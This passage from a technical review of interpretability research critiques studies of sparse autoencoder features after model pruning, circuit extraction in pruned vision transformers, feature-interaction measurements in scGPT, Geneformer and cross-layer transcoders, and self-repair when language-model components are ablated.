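If the two SAEs did start from the same initialization, they would be identical without pruning, and the survival rate would be 100% even if none of their features corresponded to anything in the model. The rates after pruning would therefore measure how much pruning changed the course of SAE training. They could still help rank pruning methods, because the shared initialization would give every comparison the same advantage. But the 0.794 for Gemma 2 would not mean that 79% of the model's features survived.

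Features that start from the same initial values can pass the usual cutoff even if training barely moves them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed that decoder vectors stay near their random initial values while the training loss levels off early. They then trained SAEs in which every decoder vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its initial value. These SAEs lost only about 6% of the explained variance, and their features scored as well as those of ordinary SAEs on automatic interpretability tests.

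### Why rare features might only appear to survive

The apparent advantage of rare features may have the same cause. Training updates a feature in a TopK SAE mainly on tokens where it fires. Each Gemma 3 SAE had 9,216 features, with 64 active per token, so an average feature fired about 14 times in a batch of 2,048 tokens. A feature a hundredth as frequent would fire about once in seven batches. It should stay closer to its initialization, unless the optimizer makes larger updates when the feature fires. Two SAEs with the same initialization would then agree on rare features mainly because training had changed those features little.

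Studies with independent starts suggest the opposite. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that recurred in nearly every run fired more than twice as often as features that almost never recurred. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000. Four types of SAE recovered between 7% and 43% of the features, and almost all of these were among the most frequent. Matches for rare features are therefore the least likely to reflect the data.

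Borobia and colleagues' results for badly damaged models also fit this explanation. Pruning half of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda left the model with a perplexity of 34,020, meaning it had lost most of its ability to predict text. Yet 65.2% of its rarest features counted as survivors, compared with 0.6% of its most frequent features.

Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs with three to five seeds per condition, so they could check this without training more. They could match a seed-0 SAE from the unpruned model with a seed-1 SAE from the pruned one. If the shared initialization is responsible, survival should fall to about 3% or less, and the advantage of rare features should shrink or reverse.

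Borobia and colleagues propose using firing rate and sparsity to predict which features survive pruning. These measures separated survivors from other features with an AUROC of about 0.80. They also advise anyone who relies on a safety-relevant feature to check its firing rate, reasoning that rare features are much more likely to survive. If the shared start produced this pattern, the advice would give false reassurance about rare features.

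### An ablation test that may measure the SAE's error

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to the model. They selected the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst. For each feature, they encoded an activation with the SAE, set the feature to zero, decoded the result and put it back into the model. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, which is zero when the two are identical. In unpruned Gemma 3, the average was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. They conclude that survival doesn't predict a feature's importance.

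Almost all of this effect may come from the SAE rather than from the missing feature. The Gemma 3 SAEs failed to explain about 37% of the variance in the activations, so inserting their output disturbs the model even with every feature intact. The ablated feature was also usually inactive where the researchers measured the effect. They looked only at the final token of 64 prompts, and an average feature fires on 0.7% of tokens, so its expected number of activations there is less than one. The feature could still have acted through earlier tokens.

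If reconstruction error dominates both averages, they should be nearly equal whatever the features do. The results after pruning also fit this explanation, since the measured effect and the SAEs' unexplained variance both fell in the two Gemma models and rose in Llama.

The current experiment can't show whether surviving features matter more, less or equally. Comparing the ablated reconstruction with the intact reconstruction, instead of with the original activation, would remove most of the problem.

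### Using an old SAE on a pruned model

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so people may want to keep using the ones they have after pruning a model. This also avoids having to match features between two SAEs, because the features stay the same and only their fit to the model can change.

Borobia and colleagues applied the public Gemma Scope SAEs to pruned models. In Gemma 3, the unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when Wanda removed half the weights, and to 7.7% with magnitude pruning. In Gemma 2, it rose from 26.7% to 37.3% with Wanda and 53.3% with magnitude pruning. Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on Wanda-pruned models up to about 50% sparsity.

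Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the model still works. The Gemma 3 model with a perplexity of 34,020 had only 2.4% of its variance unexplained. New SAEs fitted Gemma 3 better as pruning damaged it. Their unexplained variance fell from 36.7% before pruning to 24.1% after Wanda removed 60% of the weights, perhaps because the activations had become simpler.

Reconstruction may also be too easy a test of the SAE itself. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared existing SAEs with ones they trained on Wanda-pruned models. For one layer's attention output in Gemma 2 2B, the existing SAE preserved the pruned model's predictions slightly better than the new one (0.852 against 0.824, where 1 is perfect). When they pruned the SAEs for GPT-2 Small, deleting up to 90% of an SAE's weights raised the reconstruction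 error only slightly for two of the three activation types they studied. An SAE that can lose most of its weights with so little effect could also lose many correct features without noticeably raising this error.

In their 2026 study, Gupte and colleagues also used two tests that intervene on features. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. It deletes the features tied to the cue and measures how much the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features tied to one class and checks that the readout for that class suffers while the others don't. These are the averages for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, at 50% sparsity:

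| Test (higher is better) | Unpruned | Wanda | SparseGPT | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved with the SAE inserted | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.964 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.305 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.130 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.009 |

The first test alone would not have revealed how much pruning hurt the SAE on the two intervention tests. With magnitude pruning, the SAE preserved 96% of what the first test measures but lost more than half its score on the second test and nearly four-fifths on the third. Wanda did much less harm, but it still lowered the scores on the two intervention tests by 21% and 28%.

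The pattern varies between models. In Mistral 7B, magnitude pruning left the score for spurious correlation removal unchanged at 0.363, while the score for targeted probe perturbation fell from 0.050 to 0.021. Some intervention tests are also easy to pass. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random components, fixed or held near their initial values, scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

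The theory of perturbation energy explains why magnitude pruning does worst, but not the rest of these results. SparseGPT approximates the energy more closely than Wanda, so it should do less damage, yet Wanda scored higher on all three tests in the table. Gupte and colleagues also found the lowest perturbation energy in the middle layers, where average SAE damage was greatest. They suspect that changes accumulate from earlier layers. To test whether this could guide pruning, they removed 20% of the weights in the first layer, increased the share to 60% by the middle layers and kept it there. At about the same overall sparsity, perplexity after Wanda pruning fell from 212 to 148. This suggests that sparing early layers helps the model predict text, but it doesn't show that the SAEs work better.

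### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

A pruned model has fewer connections, so its circuits might be easier to trace. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, tested this idea on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned the model with Wanda and retrained the remaining weights for two passes through the training images. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that could distinguish the class from all others. The nodes included hidden units, attention heads and individual dimensions of layer outputs. Zhang replaced the activations of nodes outside the circuit with their averages.

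The first version of the paper reported that circuits in the dense (unpruned) model used 32.4% of its edges, while circuits in a model that had lost 70% of its weights used 12.9% of the original total. But the pruned model's circuits included more nodes, 41.6% of the total compared with 29.0%. Zhang concluded that pruning spreads computation over more nodes instead of isolating simpler mechanisms.

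The drop in edges is mostly due to the pruning itself. Only 30% of the edges remained, so circuits with 12.9% of the original edges used 43% of the surviving ones, a larger share than in the dense model. The first version also included a score for how accurate and compact the circuits were, which rose from 0.602 to 0.780 with pruning. Zhang defined compactness by the number of nodes, but the printed scores match a calculation using edges. When calculated using nodes, the score falls with pruning, from about 0.63 to 0.52.

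In the latest version, Zhang requires each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and compares circuits of equal fidelity using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. With these changes, circuits in the dense model contain about 15% of the nodes, and those in models with 70% or 90% of their weights removed contain 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. Pruning still doesn't reduce the number of nodes, but the large increase in the first version has almost disappeared. Zhang also tested directly whether class information had spread. In the early layers, the eight most informative hidden units identified a class about as well after 70% pruning (AUROC 0.880) as without it (0.884).

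Even the small difference in circuit size depends on the extraction method. When the training images were sorted by class, the circuits of one 90% sparse model appeared 6.1 points larger than the dense model's. With shuffled images, the gap was 1.5 points. Removing nodes also shrinks activations, which the network's normalization layers can scale back up. When Zhang allowed this, the pruned circuits looked slightly smaller than the dense ones, though the difference was within the margin of error.

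### What retraining did and what pruning did

The first version compared retrained pruned models with a dense model that had not been retrained, so differences could have come from either the pruning or the retraining. The latest version adds a dense model with the same retraining but no pruning.

| | Original dense model | Retrained dense model | 50% pruned and retrained | 70% pruned and retrained |
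|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Variance explained by an SAE | 99.3% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 94.1% |

Removing half the weights did not reduce accuracy any further than retraining alone did. Retraining alone also explains most of the drop in SAE quality. Without that control, the drop would look like a sign that pruned activations are harder to decompose. Retraining also made individual neurons worse at separating one class from the others, and this effect was much larger than the effect of pruning. Pruning slightly improved this separation in DeiT-III and slightly worsened it in DeiT-B, a related model.

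Pruning after training made these models no easier to interpret by Zhang's measures. Models trained with sparse weights from the start might still be easier to interpret, because they could learn to organize their computation differently.

### Restoring a circuit's pruned weights

Zhang's strongest evidence that the circuits contain what the model uses comes from restoring pruned weights. For each class, Zhang found a circuit in the dense model, pruned the model to 70% sparsity without retraining, and restored weights that connected nodes in that circuit. Restoring these weights, which made up 3.6% of those in the model's main layers, raised average accuracy on the target class from 70% to 84%.

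Zhang tested whether restoring any similar set of weights would help as much as restoring the circuit. The test restored equal numbers of weights from inside and outside the circuit, taken from the same layers and with similar pruning scores. After Wanda pruning, restoring weights from inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage to the class's log-probability, compared with 8% for weights from outside. After magnitude pruning, the figures were 81% and 6%. Restoring circuit weights worked better for all 100 classes.

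Other methods of choosing which weights to restore for a particular class were less effective. Recomputing Wanda's scores on images of that class alone and restoring the highest-scoring pruned weights undid 65% of the damage from Wanda pruning. Some gradient-based methods restored weights that made the model assign almost every image to the target class, so Zhang excluded methods that raised false positives or lowered accuracy on other classes.

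The damage to a class is therefore concentrated in the circuit that Zhang found for it. But that circuit may not be the only such set of nodes, or the smallest. When Zhang repeated the search for the same class, the two circuits shared only about 65% of their combined nodes. The restored weights also number about three million per class, too many to inspect individually.

### Which classes and inputs lose the most

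In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues found that pruning image classifiers could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while accuracy fell much more on a small number of classes and images. The affected images tended to be atypical or difficult, such as photographs with several objects or doubtful labels. As Zhang notes, they trained 30 models per setting to separate real effects on classes from noise.

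At moderate sparsity, noise from retraining makes the effects of pruning hard to isolate. Retraining DeiT-III without pruning changed the accuracy of individual classes almost as much as pruning to 70% sparsity did on top of retraining, with standard deviations of 5.3 and 5.7 percentage points. Pruning and retraining together changed the model's answers on about 12% of images while lowering its accuracy by only 3.3 points, but retraining alone changed 10% of answers.

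The differences between classes are more reliable at 90% sparsity, where accuracy fell to 61.5% with Wanda and 55.2% with magnitude pruning. The two methods harmed largely the same classes. Classes with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.44 for Wanda and 0.54 for magnitude pruning. In most cases, circuit size predicted the loss better than any one of the earlier explanations Zhang compared it with, such as the model's confidence in a class.

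This relationship also depends on how Zhang extracted the circuits. After adjusting for each class's original accuracy, the correlation for magnitude pruning was 0.54 with shuffled training images but 0.29 with images sorted by class. On held-out classes, adding circuit size to the other explanations clearly improved predictions only for magnitude pruning. Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images, so these results are not about rare classes.

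The language-model results from Borobia and colleagues and from Gupte and colleagues give losses averaged over text. Llama 3.2 1B degraded least. Its perplexity rose from 17.7 to 20.9 when Wanda removed 30% of its weights, and to 53.1 at 50%. Such averages barely reflect damage on rare inputs. Suppose pruning disables a feature that fires on one token in a thousand and raises the loss on those tokens by 2, a large increase. The average loss rises by only 0.002, about 1% of the increase in Llama's loss at 30% sparsity.

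Hooker and colleagues found that pruning harms performance most on atypical inputs, while Borobia and colleagues claim that rare features survive pruning best. Both could be true, because a rare feature is not the same as an unusual input. A photograph of a half-hidden dog may combine common features in an uncommon way, while a feature for a rare technical word may fire only on easy, predictable text. Borobia and colleagues also compared only feature directions. After pruning, a rare feature could keep its direction but fire on the wrong inputs, or later layers could stop responding to it.

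If shared initial weights produced the survival pattern, however, there may be no conflict to explain. A better test would take rare features that reappear across independently initialized SAEs, find the tokens on which they fire in the unpruned model, and compare the model's prediction error on those tokens before and after pruning. If the error rises no more on those tokens than on others, the rare features would have survived in a sense that matters for the model's behaviour.

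## Removing factors one at a time and in combination

Pruning removes many parts of a model at once and shows only the total damage. To find out which factors a model relies on, researchers remove chosen factors and compare the results. Removing them one at a time takes little compute, but the results are misleading when factors depend on one another. Removing a factor that has a working backup does little damage, so the factor looks useless. A small group of factors that looks dominant may also fail when the others are removed.

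### Drops, subsets and interactions

Let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the factors in the set *S* are active, and let *N* be the full set. The leave-one-out impact of factor *i* is the drop in the score when that factor alone is missing:

$$L_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

A keep-only test removes every factor outside a small set *S* and measures $v(S)$, which is what the factors in *S* can do by themselves, whereas $L_i$ measures what one factor adds when all the others are present.

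An interaction measures how much the effect of one factor depends on another. If the factors in a set *T* are already active, the interaction between *i* and *j* is

$$I(i,j\mid T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

At zero, the two contributions simply add up. A positive value means synergy, where the factors contribute more together than separately. A negative value means redundancy, where each supplies part of what the other does. Inclusion–exclusion extends the formula to larger groups by adding and subtracting the scores of all their subsets:

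$$I(S\mid T)=\sum_{R\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|R|}\,v(T\cup R).$$

The three-way interaction is the part of the effect of removing three factors together that their single effects and pairwise interactions don't explain. Computing it takes eight scores, one for each subset of the three factors that can be removed, including the empty subset.

Suppose a model scores 1 if factor A or factor B is active, and 0 otherwise. When both are active, removing either one alone leaves the score at 1. Pruning every factor whose individual removal has no effect would therefore delete both and reduce the score to 0. Now suppose the model scores 1 only if A and B are both active. Removing either one lowers the score by 1, so the individual effects add up to 2, although removing both lowers the score by only 1.

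| | Either factor is enough (OR) | The model needs both (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Drop from removing B | 0 | 1 |
| Drop from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The sign of the interaction between two factors reverses if one compares drops in score instead of the scores themselves. Removing two factors that back each other up lowers the score by more than the sum of the single drops, while removing both inputs of an AND lowers it by less. A researcher who calls every larger-than-expected joint effect "synergy" will therefore apply the word to backups when removing factors and to ANDs when adding them.

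*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a matching result for circuits. Searching for a circuit by corrupting components of a normal run finds every input of an AND but can miss inputs of an OR. Restoring components in a corrupted run does the opposite. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs all the inputs of each AND but only one input of each OR, so a circuit can reproduce the behaviour perfectly and still omit the model's backup components.

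*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) analyses activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. The effect of patching several components together includes interactions between them, which no single-component experiment measures. Knocking out parts of a known circuit in GPT-2 Small shows one such interaction directly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out how the interactions that single patches can miss also depend on the operation connecting two components, such as a normalization or a gate.

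### The cost of testing every subset

A set of *n* factors has $2^n$ subsets. Four factors have 16, the 16 factors in the hard-sparse version of scGPT have 65,536, and the 64 factors in the rank-64 version have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing every subset of the 64 factors would take about 585,000 years at a million subsets per second.

One shortcut is to test only small groups. The 64 factors form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, and testing them all is feasible if each test is fast. Another shortcut is to test every subset of a few factors, usually those that cause the largest drops when removed alone. This tends to exclude backups, which cause only small drops when removed alone.

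Researchers can also estimate each factor's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, by adding factors in random orders and averaging the factor's gain over many orders. The Shapley values of all the factors add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, so backups are included and an AND isn't counted twice. However, A and B each get half a point in both toy examples, so Shapley values don't distinguish the examples. Scoring random subsets and fitting a regression with a term for each factor and each pair would distinguish them. For 64 factors, that regression has 2,080 coefficients besides the constant.

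All these methods find common interactions more easily than rare ones. If only one of the 2,016 pairs interacts, a test of 100 random pairs has a 5% chance of including it.

### Four factors in scGPT

Kendiukhov removed the factors of the rank-64 scGPT operator one at a time, keeping the adaptor and the probes unchanged. Factors f00 to f03 accounted for 66.2% of the summed drops in performance, but that sum can differ greatly from the model's total performance. Each factor's drop combines its losses on all eight scores. The printed drops for these four factors add up to 1.205, so if they belong to the rank-64 version, the drops for all 64 factors add up to about 1.82. The intact version beats chance by a total of 1.88 on just four of the eight scores. Some of its performance therefore doesn't appear in any single drop, as one would expect if the factors are partly redundant.

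The keep-only test gives a less favourable picture of the four factors. Kendiukhov reports their scores as a share of the intact version's, which flatters them, because a random ranking would already count as recovering 53% of the monocyte/macrophage score. Subtracting the chance level *c* from both scores corrects for this:

$$\text{corrected recovery}=\frac{v(S)-c}{v(N)-c}.$$

Chance is 0.5 for an AUROC, 1/7 for accuracy on the seven branches and 1/34 for accuracy on the 34 stages.

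| Score | Intact | Four factors | Share of intact | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch, balanced accuracy | 0.820 | 0.572 | 70% | 63% |
| Stage, balanced accuracy | 0.435 | 0.191 | 44% | 40% |
| CD4 or CD8, AUROC | 0.846 | 0.699 | 83% | 58% |
| Monocyte or macrophage, AUROC | 0.951 | 0.834 | 88% | 74% |

The four factors seem to preserve the CD4/CD8 distinction better than the branches before the correction, but the order reverses afterwards. Even the best subset for CD4/CD8, which leaves out f01 and scores 0.703, falls from 83% to 59%.

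The other 60 factors account for only a third of the summed drops, and each is dispensable on its own, but removing them together eliminates more than a third of the branch accuracy above chance. Kendiukhov doesn't report the complementary test of removing f00 to f03 and keeping the rest, which would show whether the 60 can compensate for the loss of those four.

### One factor that offsets another

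Kendiukhov also tested all 15 nonempty subsets of the four factors. None matched the intact version on any score. Branch and stage accuracy were highest with all four factors, but f01 and f03 alone distinguished monocytes from macrophages better, with an AUROC of 0.902 compared with 0.834 for all four. The subset of f00, f01 and f02 had an AUROC of only 0.381, worse than guessing.

Kendiukhov's figure for the subset tests makes it possible to compute the interaction between f00 and f03 when f01 and f02 are present. The values are shares of the intact score, without a correction for chance:

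| Factors kept | Branch | Stage | CD4 or CD8 | Monocyte or macrophage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f01, f02 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| f01, f02, f00 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| f01, f02, f03 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| All four | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Interaction of f00 and f03 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The figure agrees with the AUROCs in the text, since 0.381 and 0.834 are 40% and 88% of 0.951. In AUROC units, the monocyte/macrophage interaction is

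$$0.834-0.381-0.894+0.894\approx 0.45.$$

Adding f03 to f01 and f02 doesn't change the AUROC. Adding f00 lowers it by about 0.51, and then adding f03 reverses most of that loss. The formula therefore gives f00 and f03 strong synergy, although they don't cooperate in the ordinary sense.

This casts doubt on whether f03 is the main factor that distinguishes monocytes from macrophages. Its genes distinguish both cell types from granulocytes but not from each other. Removing f03 may hurt the task mainly because nothing then counterbalances f00. The subset tests show this only when the other 60 factors are absent. Kendiukhov could check whether it holds in the full version by removing f00 and f03 together.

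Kendiukhov interprets the subset results as task-specialized circuitry. However, the adaptor is a linear map, so the factors' contributions add up in the 10 numbers that the probe receives. The interactions between factors must therefore arise in the probe, or when its outputs are converted into accuracy or AUROC, so they are not evidence about how scGPT itself combines the gene programs.

### What a fixed probe measures

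An AUROC of 0.381 means the probe puts a random monocyte and a random macrophage in the wrong order 62% of the time. The three factors therefore contain information about the distinction, but the probe applies it backwards.

A simplified probe that adds up contributions shows how this can happen. Suppose f01 and f02 together put macrophages 2 points above monocytes, f00 puts them 3 points below, and f03 puts them 3 points above. With all four factors, macrophages correctly score 2 points higher, but without f03 they score 1 point lower. The actual probe was trained on all 64 factors, when others could offset f00's error, and nothing ensured that its weights would work with only three.

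Reversing this probe's output would raise the AUROC to 0.619 without adding any information, but retraining the probe should raise it much more. Three factors contribute along only three directions in the 10-dimensional space, so unless those directions are linearly dependent, a new linear probe could ignore f00 and reach about 0.89, as f01 and f02 do alone.

The fixed probe tests whether the existing system still works with only the remaining factors, whereas retraining would test whether those factors contain enough information for the task. Kendiukhov draws the same distinction and chose the fixed probe to measure what the current model uses. The fixed probe suits a claim about explanation, but it underestimates how well four factors could perform as a small replacement model. The closest evidence on how a replacement would perform comes from the versions cut to rank 8 and 16, which lost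 substantial accuracy even with new adaptors and probes.

Setting the discarded factors to zero may also have lowered the four-factor scores. If a factor's contribution is usually positive, setting it to zero shifts every cell in the same direction. In a linear probe, a uniform shift does not change the AUROC, but it can push many cells across the boundary between two branches. With 60 factors set to zero, such shifts could account for part of the fall in branch accuracy. Replacing each discarded factor with its average would remove these shifts.

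### Pairs and triplets in Geneformer

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed 120 SAE features one at a time inside the single-cell model Geneformer and recorded how features in later layers changed. The removed features were all well annotated, with 30 from each of four layers. About 80% of the significant changes were decreases.

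The same project removed 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway. The joint effect was typically 0.74 times the sum of the single effects, and no pair showed synergy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) then tested eight triplets in 200 cells, removing the features singly, in pairs and all together. The ratio fell to 0.59 for triplets within a pathway. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only seven of 5,000 cases, each of which paired a triplet with a later feature it affected.

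The ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 do not support Kendiukhov's conclusions that redundancy deepens as more features are removed and that the model has no gates that require several features at once. In the toy examples, removing two backups should produce a ratio above 1, because removing either one alone does little. Removing both inputs of an AND produces a ratio of 0.5, and removing all three inputs of a three-way AND produces 0.33, so 0.74 and 0.59 are not evidence against such gates.

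They aren't good evidence for AND gates either. SAE feature activations normally can't fall below zero, so if removing one feature brings a later feature to zero, removing another can't reduce it further. Because 80% of the changes are decreases, this limit could affect many cases.

The unit of measurement may explain the ratios without any interaction. Kendiukhov's tracing experiments use Cohen's *d*, an average change divided by a standard deviation. Suppose that removing either of two features changes a later feature by *μ* on average, with a standard deviation of *σ* across cells. If the two changes add up and vary independently, removing both produces an average change of 2*μ* with a standard deviation of √2*σ*. The joint *d* is then only √2 times each single *d*, and the ratio is

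$$\frac{2\mu/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)}{2\mu/\sigma}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71.$$

For three features, the ratio is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The reported ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 are close to what additive effects would give, and the ratio would fall with each added feature. This explanation holds only if the combination experiments also used Cohen's *d* and divided by the spread of the change across cells, not the spread of the activations themselves. Repeating the comparison with raw changes in activation would show whether the explanation is correct.

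### Synergy among cross-layer transcoder features

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a learned dictionary that substitutes for some of a language model's layers. Each CLT feature reads activations at one layer and writes to several later layers, whereas an SAE feature describes activations in one place. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) selected a small set of features from public CLTs for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, then labelled those features.

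The basic method compares a normal prompt with a corrupted one. It scores each feature at each position in the text by multiplying the change in the feature's output by a gradient. This score estimates the feature's effect on the model's answer. The method then keeps the *K* highest-scoring feature occurrences. Because it scores features individually, it can discard ones that matter mainly in combination.

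To rescue such features, Chen and colleagues re-rank those near the cutoff. They pair each candidate *b* with eight sampled features *c* that are already in the core, and compute

$$\mathrm{Syn}(b,c)=M(\{b,c\})-M(\{b\})-M(\{c\}),$$

where *M* is how much of the model's normal behaviour the features restore. This is the interaction formula with nothing else restored. They take the median over the eight partners, set negative values to zero, and add a multiple of the result to the candidate's original score. The median makes the test conservative, since a feature that works strongly with only two or three of the eight partners gains little or nothing.

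The table shows the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the selected features, on prompts where the task is to predict which of two people receives something. Lower values are better.

| Method | Llama, *K* = 50 | Llama, *K* = 100 | Llama, *K* = 200 | Gemma, *K* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Gradient score with synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
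| Single-feature patching | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.81 |

The synergy score helps at 50 occurrences but makes no difference at 200, where most features near the old cutoff are included anyway. At 100, the best setting in a separate tuning run reduced the divergence by only about 0.001. On a second task, completing documentation for code, the gain at 50 occurrences was 0.04 for Llama and 0.01 for Gemma.

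The gain at 50 occurrences may come from measuring effects directly rather than from synergy. The basic method estimates effects from gradients, while the synergy score requires restoring features and measuring the result. Single-feature patching also measures effects directly, but without interactions. At 50 occurrences, it beat the gradient score on both models. On Gemma, it did slightly better than the synergy method. Re-ranking the same candidates by their measured single-feature effects would show how much the interactions add.

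Chen and colleagues' main example is a Llama feature that responds to tokens beginning with "J". It had a synergy of 0.156 with a later feature that detects given names, which suggests that the letter helps the model recognize a name such as "Jacob". Its interaction with a feature for "Jacob" itself was −0.375, a redundancy larger than the synergy. The re-ranking ignores this redundancy because it counts negative values as zero.

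Redundancy also seems common among the CLT features as a whole. Only about 255 of the 4,188 active feature occurrences in a typical Llama prompt had a nonzero effect when patched alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the zeros to redundancy and compensation. But other features are unlikely to exactly cancel a change thousands of times per prompt, so some of the zeros may reflect rounding or a threshold in the procedure.

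### Why the two sets of results disagree

The difference in measurement alone could explain the disagreement between Geneformer and the language models. Kendiukhov removes features from a working model, while Chen and colleagues restore features to a corrupted run, and both count a larger-than-expected combined effect as synergy. Two features that are both needed for an output (an AND) would therefore count as redundant in Kendiukhov's experiment and synergistic in Chen and colleagues'. Two features that back each other up would get the opposite labels.

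The context *T* also differs. It is nearly the full set in Kendiukhov's experiments, where all other features are active, but empty in the PIE formula. This difference may matter, since in scGPT the effect of f03 on the monocyte/macrophage score changed from zero to 0.45 when f00 was present.

The choice of features may also contribute. Kendiukhov selected annotated features, mostly from a shared pathway, which probably carry similar information. Only one triplet combined pathways, yet it produced four of the seven cases where the joint effect exceeded the sum. Requiring annotations also excludes many influential features. When Kendiukhov traced every active feature in one layer, 8 of the 20 with the most downstream effects had no annotation. Chen and colleagues selected candidates for their relevance to the prompt and kept only positive interactions, which makes them more likely to find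 synergy.

The results provide little evidence about whether the models themselves differ. To test that, researchers would have to choose feature pairs by the same rule in each model, record four scores for each pair (with neither feature present, with each one alone, and with both), and measure the effects in raw units.

### When other components appear to compensate

Removing a component from a language model often does less damage than the component's contribution suggests, because later components compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. The drop in performance from removing one component therefore reflects both the loss of that component and the response of the rest of the network.

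Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the two using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They measure the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two names. Retrieval heads raise this difference by finding the right name earlier in the sentence, while copy-suppression heads lower it. When Gupta and colleagues remove retrieval heads, the fall in the difference is exactly

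$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

Here *D* is the direct contribution of the removed heads, *R* is the reduction in suppression, *B* is the extra contribution from other components, and *N* is a correction for the final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Extra contributions from other components accounted for 0.51 logits of this, and the reduction in suppression accounted for 0.32.

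Repair was much weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters ended 0.05 logits higher, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost about 0.38 logits. One reason is that the smaller model's suppression heads normally subtract 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so it has more suppression to release.

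A leave-one-out test on the small model would wrongly suggest that its retrieval heads have no effect. Gupta and colleagues checked this in a separate experiment with heads that contribute about 0.8 logits. Removing these heads raised the small model's score by 0.07, but removing them while holding the responding heads at their normal outputs lowered it by 0.73. Many studies of features and circuits use models of this size or smaller, so their results from removing one component at a time may be especially unreliable. The evidence on scale comes from one type of sentence, although the OPT models showed a similar trend.

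In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the parts responsible for self-repair do the same thing before and after a removal, rather than reacting to the damage. Suppose a neuron adds 1 point to the correct answer and a later component always subtracts half of whatever that neuron adds. The intact score is 0.5. Removing the neuron lowers the score to 0, a drop of only half the neuron's contribution, even though nothing took over its job. The interaction formula gives 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5, which counts as redundancy. A negative interaction therefore doesn't show that either part could replace the other.

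Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these components were counterweights. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a loss should instead stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted to three signal settings also predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings fairly well. The pattern held only within the signal's normal range, and two intermediate settings can't rule out a gentle curve.

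The same work shows why different kinds of ablation disagree. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which is true. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value *v* on a scale

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where *m* is the midpoint and Δ is the neuron's value on the matching statement minus its value on the current one. The normal value has *λ* = 1, the midpoint has *λ* = 0, and the matching statement's value has *λ* = −1. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives *λ* = −2, which goes well past the value for a false statement. On the false statement it gives *λ* = 2, which strengthens the correct signal. Replacing the neuron with its average, 2, removes the signal in both cases. "Removing" a component by setting it to zero can thus reverse or strengthen its signal.

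Counterweights may not explain every case. Ahmad and colleagues also tested a circuit in GPT-2 Small that handles the same kind of sentence Gupta and colleagues used in their experiments. Seven of the ten testable heads fitted the straight-line pattern, all as counterweights, which leaves three unexplained.

Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removes blocks of a vision model in groups and pairs. Its control applies a disturbance of the same size in the same place, but unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not just on the size of the disturbance.

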